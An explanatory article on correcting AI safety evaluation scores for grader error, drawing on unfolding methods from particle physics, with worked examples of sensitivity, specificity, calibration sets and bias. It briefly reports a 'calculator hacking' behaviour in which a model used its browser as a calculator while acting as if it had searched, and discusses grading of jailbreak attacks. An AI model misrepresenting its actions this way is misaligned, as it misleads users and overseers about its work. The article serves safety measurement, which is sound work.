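# Recovering true behavior from noisy safety evaluations: lessons from unfolding in particle physics

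## Why a graded score is not the true rate

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model does something its developer doesn't want it to do, such as helping with a weapon or deceiving a user. Evaluators send the model a set of prompts and collect its responses. A second program, the grader ("judge" in much of the literature), then labels each response, because paying people to read them all would cost too much. The grader is usually another language model. A failure is a response that shows the unwanted behavior according to careful human labels. Evaluators want to know the true failure rate, θ, but they usually publish the flagged rate, f, which is the share of responses that the grader labels as failures.

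Particle physicists have a similar problem. A detector records each particle's energy with some error, so a histogram of recorded energies is a distorted copy of the true one. Physicists correct the distortion with a procedure called unfolding. They have practiced it since the 1980s, and much of what they have learned is about how the correction itself can mislead. Evaluators of AI models have only begun to correct their scores.

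### Behavior, grader errors and luck

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took conversations that users had held with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Graders built on GPT-5 then checked replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. One was "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues state that all their rates are outputs of fixed grading procedures, which they had validated but which "may be imperfect." They used the same graders before and after release, so a grader that misses half of all failures would miss half both times. A match between forecast and outcome is therefore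 evidence that the simulation is accurate, but not that the graders are.

A published rate of this kind mixes the model's behavior on the test with the grader's errors and with luck, since another draw of prompts and responses would have given a somewhat different count. Only luck shrinks as the test grows. To see why, take a grader that gives pass/fail labels. Its sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it flags a true failure, and its specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes a response that is not a failure. Flags come from failures and from acceptable responses alike, so over many responses the flagged rate settles at

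f = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)·(1 − θ).

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulate a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If such a grader looks for failures and 10% of responses are failures, it flags 9 true failures and 27 acceptable responses out of every 100, so the published rate is 36%. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 75%, where the score happens to be right, and above that the score is too low. An evaluator therefore cannot correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount.

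With 1,000 responses, chance moves the 36% score by about 3 points either way. With 10,000, it moves the score by about 1 point, but the 26 points of grader error remain. Lee and colleagues point out that the usual error bars on evaluation scores assume that the grader's labels are true. In their simulation, 95% intervals computed from the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of θ.

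False flags distort the measured rate more when real failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable response in 10,000 adds about 10 flags per 100,000, several times the rate OpenAI forecast for calculator hacking. Interpreting a rate that low requires knowing the grader's false-flag rate to within a few cases per 100,000. Correcting the grades also cannot reveal failures that, by chance, did not occur in the sample. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

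### How large the grader's errors are in practice

Researchers have measured large grading errors on safety data, in both directions. Much of the evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares a dedicated classifier with prompted language models on the same responses. The classifier flagged too many responses and the language models missed too many failures, so the measured success rate of the attacks depended on the grader. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), prompted language models also tend to overrate the harm of replies that agree to help in vague terms but contain nothing useful. A grader's error rates therefore depend partly on the kinds of responses it grades.

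Such errors can change how attacks rank. Evaluators often count an attack as successful if the grader flags any one of several responses, so each additional response is another chance for a false flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that are true failures. This adjustment corrects for false flags but not for missed failures.

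*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines the failures missed by a grader of customer-transaction agents. The grader's sensitivity was roughly 0.2, but this is the share of failure patterns it caught, not individual failing responses, so it cannot go straight into the equation above. If we know only that such a grader flagged nothing, and have no human labels, the true rate could be almost anything.

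*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) tries to separate changes in behavior from grader error in models that store their parameters at reduced precision to save memory. At 4-bit precision, an automatic detector found 4.7 percentage points fewer refusals of harmful requests. After calibration against human labels, about 2.6 of those points were new harmful compliance and about 1.0 were replies that neither refused nor did harm. The other 1.1 points were responses that people would still call refusals but the detector missed. This breakdown assumes that responses with the same automatic labels are equally likely to be harmful at both precisions. The researchers had only 51 human-labeled responses to check this, and the interval for the difference in that likelihood ran from −23 to 31 points. A difference of 2.6 points would be enough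 to erase the estimated rise in harmful compliance.

### The folding equation

Physicists write down the distortion before they try to remove it. They divide the range of energies into bins and count the particles in each. Because the detector is imprecise, some particles whose true energy lies in one bin end up in a neighboring bin. Kuusela (2025), in *Introduction to Unfolding Methods in High Energy Physics*, gives the standard form:

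µ = Kλ, with observed counts y ~ Poisson(µ).

Here λ is the list of expected true counts, one for each bin, and µ is the list of expected recorded counts. K is the response matrix, whose entry K_ij is the probability that the detector records an event in bin i when the true value lies in bin j. The observed counts y scatter randomly around µ following the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. Folding means computing µ from λ, and unfolding means estimating λ from y.

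Grades fit the same equation. If the grader grades every response, each column of K sums to 1, and dividing both sides by the total number of responses gives

q = Kp,

where p holds the true share of each grade and q the share that the grader is expected to report. For pass/fail labels K has four entries (Se and 1 − Se for failures, 1 − Sp and Sp for acceptable responses), and the equation reduces to the one for f. The noise differs slightly, because an evaluator fixes the number of responses in advance while a physicist does not choose how many particles arrive. The counts then follow a multinomial distribution, which is close to the Poisson for rare grades.

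An example with invented numbers shows how folding affects a severity scale. Suppose 80% of responses are harmless, 15% mildly harmful and 5% severely harmful, and the grader labels 2% of the harmless, 20% of the mild and 70% of the severe responses "severe." The expected share of severe grades is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.081, or 8.1%, compared with the true 5%. If the grader also labels 8% of the harmless, 50% of the mild and 25% of the severe responses "mild," the expected share of mild grades is 15.2%, which is close to the true 15% even though about half of those grades are wrong.

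*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) derives this equation for language-model graders, with a separate matrix for each pairing of a grader with a tested model. Graders do differ in their matrices, as detectors differ in their responses. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reports the matrices of three models that used a five-point scale to score the general quality, not the safety, of answers to image tasks. Phi-4 gave mostly 4s whatever the true score was, while Gemini favored 1 and 5 and rarely gave 2 or 3.

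The terms of the two fields match as follows.

| Particle physics | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Particle or collision event | Response of the tested model |
| Detector | Grader |
| True energy | True grade, from the reference label (a careful human label) |
| Recorded energy | Grade that the grader gives |
| True histogram, λ | True shares, p (θ for pass/fail) |
| Expected recorded histogram, µ | Expected grade shares, q (f for pass/fail) |
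| Response matrix, K | Grader's confusion matrix, scaled so that each column sums to 1 |
| Simulated events of known energy | Calibration set: responses with both a reference label and a grade |
| Events that the detector misses | Responses that the grader leaves ungraded |

The analogy is weakest in the row on simulation. Physicists can simulate as many events of known energy as they have the computing power for, while evaluators have to pay people for reference labels and usually have few of them.

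### Why physicists unfold, and why some object

Kuusela lists four reasons to correct a recorded histogram for detector effects rather than publish it as is. Physicists cannot directly compare raw histograms from different detectors. Theorists may later want to test a prediction that did not exist when the experiment ran. Other analyses take the spectrum as an input, as when physicists fit the distribution of momentum among the constituents of a proton. A corrected spectrum is also easier to interpret. Gras (2024), in *Unfolding*, describes the aim as a more fundamental result that does not depend on the apparatus.

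Each reason has a plausible counterpart in safety work, though the parallel is an inference from physics. Two laboratories cannot compare flagged rates if they use different graders, and the jailbreak study shows that this is true even when the responses are identical. A risk estimate that multiplies a failure rate by the number of users must be calculated from the true rate θ, not the flagged rate f.

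Kuusela considers it debatable whether later theories are a reason to unfold, because one could fold the theory instead. A theorist who has K can compute the histogram that a prediction implies for that detector and compare it with the raw data. This avoids inverting K, which can magnify noise enormously. Gras adds that unfolding can only reduce the information in a measurement, and that smoothing, when needed, can bias the result. Many analyses avoid smoothing by making their bins about as wide as the detector's resolution. An evaluator could likewise fold the claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time and compare the result with the raw grades. Folding is less help when there is no claim to fold, as when two laboratories want to compare their results.

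### One problem under several names

Researchers in different fields have repeatedly solved the folding equation, often without knowing of one another's work. The best-known unfolding algorithm starts from a guess at the true histogram, folds it, compares the result with the data, adjusts the guess and repeats. Richardson published it for optics in 1972 and Lucy for astronomy in 1974, and both fields call it Lucy–Richardson deconvolution. Particle physicists arrived at it in the 1980s and mostly name it after D'Agostini, whose version appeared in 1995. It also goes by "iterative Bayesian unfolding," which Kuusela considers a misnomer because the procedure converges to an ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate. In 1985 Blobel described another approach, which he called unfolding, that adds a penalty for jagged answers. Adding a preference of this kind is called regularization, and it reduces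 noise but introduces some bias.

Machine-learning researchers study this problem as quantification, the task of estimating what share of a set of items belongs to each class rather than the class of each item. Forman proposed it as a task in its own right in 2005. Ordinal quantification is the version with ordered classes, such as one to five stars. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (Bunse, Moreo and colleagues, 2023) argues that it is the same problem as unfolding, and that the unfamiliar word kept the two communities apart. On this argument, the bins into which physicists divide an energy range are ordered classes. Both fields estimate a matrix K by counting how often labeled items of each true class produce each observed outcome, and both solve q = Kp for p. If a trained classifier replaces the physicists' binning of detector signals, the matrix and the observed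 shares become exactly those of a standard quantification method.

The fields did differ in their use of smoothing. In *Unification of Algorithms for Quantification and Unfolding*, Bunse and Morik compare three unfolding methods with seven from quantification, and only the three unfolding methods include some form of smoothing. The simplest quantification method, "classify and count," just reports the share of items that the classifier puts in each class. They show that this amounts to assuming a perfect classifier, with K equal to the identity matrix. Reporting a raw safety score likewise assumes a perfect grader.

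Bunse and colleagues then added the physicists' smoothing to quantification methods and got better estimates on two datasets, one of book reviews with one to five stars and one of telescope recordings in 12 energy classes. This is good evidence that the technique works outside physics, but weaker evidence about safety grades, because neither dataset involves a language model grading another model's responses. The researchers also had 20,000 labeled items for training, while Lee and colleagues simulate a calibration set of 200.

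Researchers have so far tried simpler methods on safety grades. The jailbreak studies multiply by precision, and *Catching One in Five* works through the standard pass/fail correction as an illustration. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies that correction to an interactive evaluation of language models, though it isn't clear that the evaluation is a safety test. The correction shrank the difference between two conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Work on whole distributions of grades is further from safety. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) corrects scores from 1 to 5 on general-quality data and treats GPT-4's scores as the truth. Lee and colleagues use simulated grades and invert a six-grade matrix without smoothing.

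Searches of preprints posted since 2025 found none that apply regularized unfolding to safety grades. The Python package qunfold already implements methods from both fields, so software is not the obstacle. But physicists use smoothing on the assumption that neighboring classes have similar shares, and nearly all of a well-behaved model's responses may fall in the lowest grade of a severity scale. It is an open question whether smoothing would help in that case.

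## Measuring the grader's errors

To correct a score, an evaluator needs the response matrix K, which nobody knows in advance. Estimating it is a matter of counting. The evaluator collects responses, asks people to label each one carefully, runs the grader on the same responses and computes, for each true class, the share that received each grade:

K_ij ≈ (responses with label j and grade i) / (all responses with label j).

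Suppose people label 300 responses and find 100 failures. If the grader flags 85 of the failures and 12 of the 200 acceptable responses, its estimated sensitivity is 0.85 and its estimated specificity is 0.94. Lee and colleagues use the same formula for scales with more than two grades. It is also the usual method at the Large Hadron Collider, as Zhu, Marini and colleagues (2025) explain in *Response Matrix Estimation in Unfolding Differential Cross Sections*. Physicists simulate collisions, pass the particles through a simulated detector and count how many from each true bin end up in each recorded bin. They know the true energies exactly because they generated them, but the simulated detector may differ from the real one. Evaluators, by contrast, can run the real grader but rely on human labels, which can be wrong.

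Each column of K covers one true class, so it does not depend on how common that class is in the calibration set, as long as the grader treats the class the same way in calibration and in the evaluation. Precision does depend on how common failures are. It is 88% in the example, but would drop to about 13% if the same grader ran on responses of which 1% were failures. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* gives a dedicated classifier's sensitivity (0.974) and precision (0.835) on 596 labeled responses, but only the sensitivity can go into K. *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a test of safety graders, reports the share of unsafe responses that each grader passes and the share of safe ones that it flags, which are enough to fill in a pass/fail matrix.

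### Who supplies the truth

Lee and colleagues assume that human labelers agree, or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when the labels contain errors. The measured sensitivity and specificity then describe how well the grader agrees with the labelers, which may be quite different from how well it agrees with the truth.

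Labelers' errors can distort the grader's measured sensitivity, as an invented example shows. Suppose 5% of responses are true failures, and labelers recognize 95% of these but also mistake 2% of acceptable responses for failures. Because most responses are acceptable, about 29% of those labeled "failure" are in fact acceptable. A grader with a true sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, whose errors are independent of the labelers', will have a measured sensitivity of only 0.66. Correcting the flagged rate with the measured sensitivity and specificity removes the grader's errors but keeps the labelers'. The result is 6.65%, the rate the labelers would have reported had they read every response, rather than the true 5%.

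The damage is worse if the evaluator has added failures to the calibration set until they make up half of it. The failures that labelers miss are then about 5% of the responses labeled "acceptable." The grader flags most of them, so its false-flag rate appears to be 9.1% instead of 5%. Correcting the original evaluation with these values gives a failure rate of 0.16%, when the true rate is 5%. An evaluator can safely change the mix of classes in a calibration set only if the labels are nearly free of error.

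Choi and colleagues show that the evaluator can recover the grader's true error rates by solving a second equation of the same form, with the labelers in the role of the detector. The evaluator must know the labelers' own error rates, for example from a subset that experts have reviewed, and labeler and grader errors must be independent within each true class. Independence is doubtful for safety grades, because a vague reply that sounds compliant may fool a hurried labeler as well as a language model. These shared errors look like agreement and make the grader seem more accurate than it is.

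With one fallible label per response and no other information, the evaluator cannot tell the labeler's errors from the grader's. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compares three language-model graders with a single annotator on 200 free-form answers to medical questions, and concludes that a grader that disagrees is "differently calibrated rather than demonstrably wrong." Collecting several labels per response helps, and *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) points to the classical method for using them, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method starts from a guess at the true labels, estimates each annotator's reliability from that guess, revises the guess by giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats. Like the correction of Choi and colleagues, it normally assumes that errors are independent.

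Graders and human labelers sometimes disagree because they define failure differently. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated responses from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged whether the model complied, not whether its answer was accurate, so malicious code that would not run could still count as a failure. A grader that looks for usable harmful content would seem to miss failures when compared with these labels, even if it applied its own standard correctly. The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves and hired outside labelers, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, to label another 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labels, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. That is reassuring, but with a sample of 90, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%, and the invented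 example shows how much errors of a few percent can matter when failures are rare.

### How many labels each class needs

The noise in each column of K depends on how many labeled examples that class has. *Know Thy Judge* uses 100 examples, split evenly between safe and unsafe. With 50 labeled failures and a sensitivity near 0.9, chance can move the sensitivity estimate by about 8 percentage points either way.

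An even split is rarely the best use of a fixed number of labels. Errors in the measured sensitivity affect the corrected rate in proportion to the share of failures, and errors in the measured specificity affect it in proportion to the share of acceptable responses. The more common class therefore usually deserves more labels. Lee and colleagues treat correct answers as the positive class. With failures in that role, their rule is

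acceptable responses to label ≈ (1/f − 1) · √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)) × failures to label.

If the grader flags 20% of responses and its two error rates are equal, the evaluator should label four acceptable responses for every failure. Since Se and Sp are unknown at the start, Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set, perhaps ten responses of each class, and using those estimates to split the remaining labels between the two classes.

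The rule assumes that both Se and Sp are close to 1. Choi and colleagues give a version without this assumption, in which the ratio of failures to acceptable responses is

θ·√(Se(1 − Se)) : (1 − θ)·√(Sp(1 − Sp)).

The exact rule requires the true failure rate, which the evaluator is trying to find and so in practice has to guess. The two rules can differ considerably when failures are rare and false flags are common. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a true failure rate of 10%, the approximate rule calls for 3 acceptable responses per failure and the exact rule calls for 14. However, the approximate rule loses little precision in this case, and both rules do better than an even split.

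Lee and colleagues also say that about 200 labels in total, split evenly, are enough for a 95% interval shorter than 0.1 when a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity has a flagged rate of 30%. This example is unusually favorable because a specificity of 0.7 produces a flagged rate of 30% even when there are no failures. The corrected rate is therefore 0, and the part of the interval below 0 is cut off. Even so, their formula gives a length of 0.13 for 200 labels in total, and 0.096 for 200 in each class. If the flagged rate is 50%, 200 labels in total give an interval of about 0.21. Evaluators should calculate the number for their own case rather than adopt 200 as a standard.

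Both allocation rules assume that the evaluator can obtain as many failures as the rule requires, but nobody knows which responses are failures until someone labels them. If 1% of responses are failures, finding 50 of them by random sampling takes about 5,000 labels, which Choi and colleagues leave out of their comparison. When failures are rare, the rules require few failures and many acceptable responses, and at the lowest failure rates, labeling the acceptable responses becomes the largest part of the work. If people label m acceptable responses and the grader flags none of them, the 95% upper limit on its false-flag rate is about 3/m. Showing that a grader wrongly flags fewer than one acceptable response in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 labeled acceptable responses with no false flags.

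If calibrating the grader takes this many labels, it may not be worthwhile, since a random sample of labeled responses already gives a direct estimate of the failure rate. Choi and colleagues had eight language models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. For the same precision, calibrating the grader needed fewer human labels than direct labeling in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. The study tested correctness rather than safety, but it is a reason not to assume that an automated grader saves labels.

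### Which responses to label

Labeling only the responses that the grader flagged, which is tempting when failures are rare, measures the grader's precision but not its sensitivity, because nobody looks at the failures it missed.

Suppose a grader flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and people check only those 100 and confirm 60 as failures. If the other 900 responses contain no failures, the grader's sensitivity is 1 and the true failure rate is 6%. If they contain 90, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the true rate is 15%. The labels are consistent with both cases. Specificity changes much less, from about 0.96 in the first case to 0.95 in the second. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, which arises when only patients with a positive screening test go on to a definitive one. Choi and colleagues trace it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

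Estimating the sensitivity also requires labeling a random sample of the passed responses and weighting the results by the size of each group. If people label 100 of the 900 passed responses and find 3 failures, the estimate is 27 missed failures among the 900, and the estimated sensitivity is 60/87, or about 0.69. This estimate is rough because each failure in the sample represents nine in the full group. Allowing for chance in that sample, the sensitivity could be from about 0.44 to 0.91.

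*A Coin Flip for Safety* is a large audit that used a filter of this kind. The researchers attacked four models with 100 harmful requests and had one grader, StrongREJECT, score every response from 0 to 1. To limit cost, people labeled only responses that scored above 0.5. Most attacks fail, and one method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so a random sample would have consisted mostly of plain refusals. The two batches of labels total 6,642, which matches the abstract, though another passage gives 6,442.

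The researchers then tested four other graders on this set. The set's acceptable responses had all misled StrongREJECT, and its failures had all been caught by StrongREJECT. The audit's near-chance accuracies therefore describe a filtered set, not everything the attacks produced. They help answer the researchers' main question, how far to trust a reported success, but they would make a poor response matrix. For example, if a grader wrongly flags 40% of these misleading responses but only 0.5% of other acceptable ones, and the misleading kind makes up 2% of all acceptable responses, the grader's overall false-flag rate is 1.3%. An evaluator who took the rate from the filtered set would put 40% into K instead.

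### Noise in the estimated matrix

Even with perfect labels and a random sample, K is noisy because it is estimated from a limited number of examples. Kuusela notes that physicists unfold with the estimated matrix as if it were the true one. Zhu and colleagues tested the consequences on a simulated spectrum with 40 bins, for which they could calculate the true matrix. They estimated the matrix from 100,000 simulated events, used it to unfold a separate sample of a million, and repeated this 1,000 times. The estimates were noisiest at the high end of the spectrum, where there were few events.

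Zhu and colleagues also computed each matrix's condition number, which is the largest factor by which inverting the matrix can magnify relative errors in the data. It was 1.7 × 10^17 for the true matrix, compared with a median of 2.6 × 10^3 for the matrices estimated by counting. When they unfolded without smoothing, the true matrix gave the worst results in most bins, and simple counting, the crudest of the five estimation methods they compared, gave the best.

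This happens because the detector blurs neighboring bins together. If a spectrum is jagged, alternating between high and low bins, the highs and lows nearly cancel in the recorded data. To restore them, inversion has to multiply what is left by an enormous factor, and it multiplies the noise in the data by the same factor. Random errors in an estimated matrix make the cancellation look less complete than it is, so inverting that matrix magnifies jagged patterns less. The sampling noise in the matrix therefore acts as hidden smoothing and adds no information about the true spectrum.

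The same effect occurs with a nearly worthless pass/fail grader. If its sensitivity is 0.501 and its specificity is 0.5, Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.001. Correcting the flagged rate means dividing by J, which multiplies the noise in that rate by 1,000. When J is estimated from 100 labels per class, chance alone typically puts the estimate about 0.07 away from zero, so the noise grows only about 14-fold and the corrected rate looks steadier, although it is still meaningless.

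When Zhu and colleagues deliberately added moderate smoothing, the order reversed, with the true matrix generally giving the smallest errors and simple counting the largest. They recommend explicit smoothing because the results for every matrix, estimated or true, became much worse as the smoothing approached zero. The lesson for evaluators is an inference from physics, and it probably matters little on short scales with a decent grader. The three-grade example in the previous section, for instance, has a condition number of about 3. The lesson could matter for a 100-point scale or a very weak grader. In those cases, a stable result without smoothing would not prove that the evaluator has enough labels, and adding more labels could make the result less stable.

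Better use of the same examples can improve the estimate of K. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the detector treats similar energies in similar ways, so that crowded bins help to estimate sparse ones. Their most accurate method assumed that the recording errors have the same shape at every energy and differ only in size and offset. It did very well in the simulation that satisfied this assumption and poorly at low energies in a more realistic one. For severity scales with rare grades, Lee and colleagues similarly propose merging those grades or assuming that the grader seldom misses by more than a step or two. Such assumptions need checking against the labels. Gemini often gives grades of 1 or 5, so it may well violate the assumption that large misses are rare.

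Physicists have not settled how to carry the remaining noise in K through to the final error bars. In *Systematic Uncertainties in Unfolding Considering the Likelihood Formalism*, Brenner, Burgard and Croft (2025) let the fit adjust the simulated counts slightly, with a penalty for moving them further than chance would explain. They class this noise as a systematic uncertainty, partly because physicists can reduce it by running more simulations. Zhu and colleagues know of no systematic study of how well the standard treatments work. Evaluators who use pass/fail grades have an advantage here, because the interval that Lee and colleagues derive has a separate term for the noise in each of the grader's two error rates.

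## Correcting a pass/fail rate

Once an evaluator has estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity, recovering the true failure rate takes a few lines of algebra, starting from the first section's equation for the flagged rate:

f = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)·(1 − θ) = (1 − Sp) + J·θ,

where J is Youden's J, or Se + Sp − 1. The second form is a straight line. A model that never fails still has a flagged rate of 1 − Sp, and each extra point of true failures raises the flagged rate by J points. To get back to θ, the evaluator subtracts the false-flag rate and divides by J:

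θ = (f + Sp − 1) / J.

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for screening tests in medicine, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders. The estimator requires J to be above zero. If J is zero, the grader flags failures and acceptable responses at the same rate, so the flagged rate contains no information about θ.

Most of this section uses the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, applied to a model that truly fails 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 responses, the grader flags 18 of the 20 failures and 49 of the 980 acceptable responses. The flagged rate is 6.7%, and about three in four flags are false. The correction gives (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.02, the true rate.

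### How uncertain the corrected rate is

In practice f, Sp and Se are all estimates, and errors in them affect the result very unequally. In the example, an error of one point in f moves the corrected rate by 1/J, or 1.18 points. An error of one point in Sp moves it by (1 − θ)/J, or 1.15 points, while the same error in Se moves it by θ/J, or only 0.02 points. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by the sampling variance of its estimate and adding them up gives the variance of the corrected rate:

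Var ≈ [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J².

Here n is the number of graded responses, m₀ the number of labeled acceptable responses and m₁ the number of labeled failures. Dividing by J² widens the interval when the grader is weak. Halving J doubles the interval's width even if nothing else changes.

Suppose the evaluator grades 2,000 responses and has labels for 100 failures and 400 acceptable responses. The corrected rate is 2.0% ± 2.8 points at 95% confidence. Uncertainty in the specificity accounts for 78% of the variance, the flagged rate for almost all of the rest, and the sensitivity for about 0.2%. Grading a million more responses would narrow the interval only to ± 2.5 points, while labeling 4,000 acceptable responses instead of 400 would narrow it to ± 1.5. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) finds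 the same imbalance in a related method. In that method, at a failure rate of 2%, an error in the false-flag rate biases the estimate 49 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity.

The plain formula breaks down when counts are small. If the grader happened to flag none of the 400 acceptable responses, Sp(1 − Sp) would be zero, and the formula would treat the specificity as known exactly. Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjusted interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014 for estimates of disease prevalence. The evaluator adds one correct and one incorrect grade to the counts for each class in the calibration set, and about two flags and two passes to the evaluation itself. They then recompute every quantity in the formula from the padded counts. For a 95% interval, they also shift the center by

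2 · 1.96² · [ θ·Se(1 − Se)/(m₁ + 2) − (1 − θ)·Sp(1 − Sp)/(m₀ + 2) ],

and cut off whatever falls below 0 or above 1. In the example the interval runs from 0 to 4.6% with 400 labeled acceptable responses, and from 0.6% to 3.6% with 4,000. Only the larger calibration set provides good evidence that the model fails at all.

Lee and colleagues tested this interval on their simulated grader. They treat correct answers as the positive class, so the grader's sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 mean that it catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable responses. They simulated 10,000 datasets for each of 21 true rates, each with 1,000 graded responses and 200 labels, and the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21. The simulated grader had the same error rates in calibration and evaluation, so this result confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence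 that the interval works with real graders.

A second test used real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini predict the votes, used a tenth of them for calibration and repeated this with 100 random splits. For the six models tested, the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

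### Estimates below zero

The corrected rate is negative whenever the grader flags a smaller share of the evaluation responses than of the acceptable responses in the calibration set. In the example with 400 labeled acceptable responses, this happens by chance about 8% of the time. For a model that never fails, it happens about half the time.

Replacing a single negative estimate with zero, or clipping it, always brings it closer to the truth, because no true rate is below zero. But clipping biases the average of many estimates upward. Suppose an evaluator checks 20 kinds of misbehavior that the model never shows, and calibrates the grader separately for each. The unclipped estimates scatter around zero and average close to zero, but the clipped ones average about 0.6%, entirely because of the clipping.

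Clipping can also hide a sign that the calibration set is the wrong one. An estimate of −4% would be almost three standard errors below zero, which rarely happens by chance. More likely, the grader wrongly flags responses less often in the evaluation than it did in calibration. Clipping changes the estimate to 0% and shrinks the interval to the single point 0, which looks like certainty. Evaluators can avoid both problems by also recording the unclipped values.

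### Multiplying by precision

A simpler correction is to multiply the flagged rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are right. The difficulty is that sensitivity and specificity are probabilities of a grade given the truth, while precision is a probability of the truth given a grade. Bayes' rule connects them:

precision = Se·θ / f.

Because this formula contains θ, precision changes with the failure rate, as the previous section showed. Suppose the evaluator in the example measures precision on a calibration set in which half the responses are failures. There the grader correctly flags 45% of all responses and wrongly flags 2.5%, so its precision is 0.947. Multiplying 6.7% by 0.947 gives 6.3%, over three times the true rate. This estimate is too high because the grader's precision on the evaluated responses is only 0.27, whereas the value of 0.947 reflects the calibration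 set's failure rate as well as the grader's errors.

If the evaluator measures precision on a random sample of the evaluated responses, this error disappears, and the result is 0.27 × 6.7% = 1.8%. This is Se·θ, the share of responses that are failures and that the grader caught. The result still excludes the failures the grader missed, so with a sensitivity of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same procedure would give 1.0%.

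*A Coin Flip for Safety* does better here, because its labels come from the same kinds of attacks and models whose success rates it corrects. The adjustment was large. Of the 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, people rated 1,437 (22%) as harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). The corrected success rates still leave out harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed.

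Physicists use a close relative of this method called bin-by-bin correction. They simulate the experiment, divide the simulated true count in each bin by the simulated recorded count, and multiply the real recorded count by that factor. For the "failure" bin of a pass/fail grader, the factor is precision divided by sensitivity, which accounts for missed failures. In the example, the correction gives exactly 2.0% if the factor is computed on the right population, but 7.1% if it is computed on the half-failures set.

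The *Handbook of LHC Higgs Cross Sections* (2016) has a formula for the bias in each bin:

bias = (simulated true / simulated recorded − real true / real recorded) × observed count.

In the example, the two ratios are 1.053 and 0.299, and multiplying their difference by 6.7% gives a bias of 5.1 points. The bias is zero if the simulated spectrum is correct, but physicists cannot know whether it is until they have made the measurement. *Unfolding of differential energy spectra in the MAGIC experiment* (2007), a paper on a gamma-ray telescope, also calls this dependence on the simulation the most severe drawback of an otherwise simple and stable method. Slides from DESY's *Terascale Statistics Tools School* (2010) describe correction factors as "very popular" in the field and quote the physicist Roger Barlow, who called them "a disaster" because corrected data tend to follow the simulation.

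A correction that follows the simulation would be especially harmful when a developer wants to know whether a new model is safer. Suppose an evaluator computes the right factor, 0.299, for an old model that fails 2% of the time, and applies it to a new model that fails 0.5% of the time. The grader flags 5.4% of the new model's responses, so the corrected rate is 1.6%. The failure rate has fallen by three quarters, but it appears to have fallen by only a fifth. If the new model instead failed 8% of the time, four times as often as the old one, its corrected rate would be only 3.5%.

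*Data Unfolding Methods in High Energy Physics* (Schmitt, 2016) demonstrates the bias by correcting an artificial momentum spectrum with a simulation that assumed a somewhat different one. Folding the corrected spectrum back through the response matrix should reproduce the recorded data. The bin-by-bin result gave 4,521 events instead of 4,584 and fitted the individual bins badly, while matrix inversion reproduced the data exactly. Schmitt concludes that the bin-by-bin method is "clearly disfavoured." An evaluator can run the same check. If the true failure rate were 6.3%, the grader in the example would flag 10.4% of responses, but it flagged only 6.7%.

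Inversion can produce estimates with very high variance, which explains why the older bin-by-bin method survived. In *Comparison of unfolding methods using RooFitUnfold*, Brenner, Verschuuren and colleagues (2020) found that inversion's variance in a 20-bin example was many orders of magnitude larger than that of any other method they tried. In a second example, with two peaks, they gradually distorted the true spectrum away from the simulated one. The bias of the bin-by-bin method grew with the distortion, while that of inversion hardly changed.

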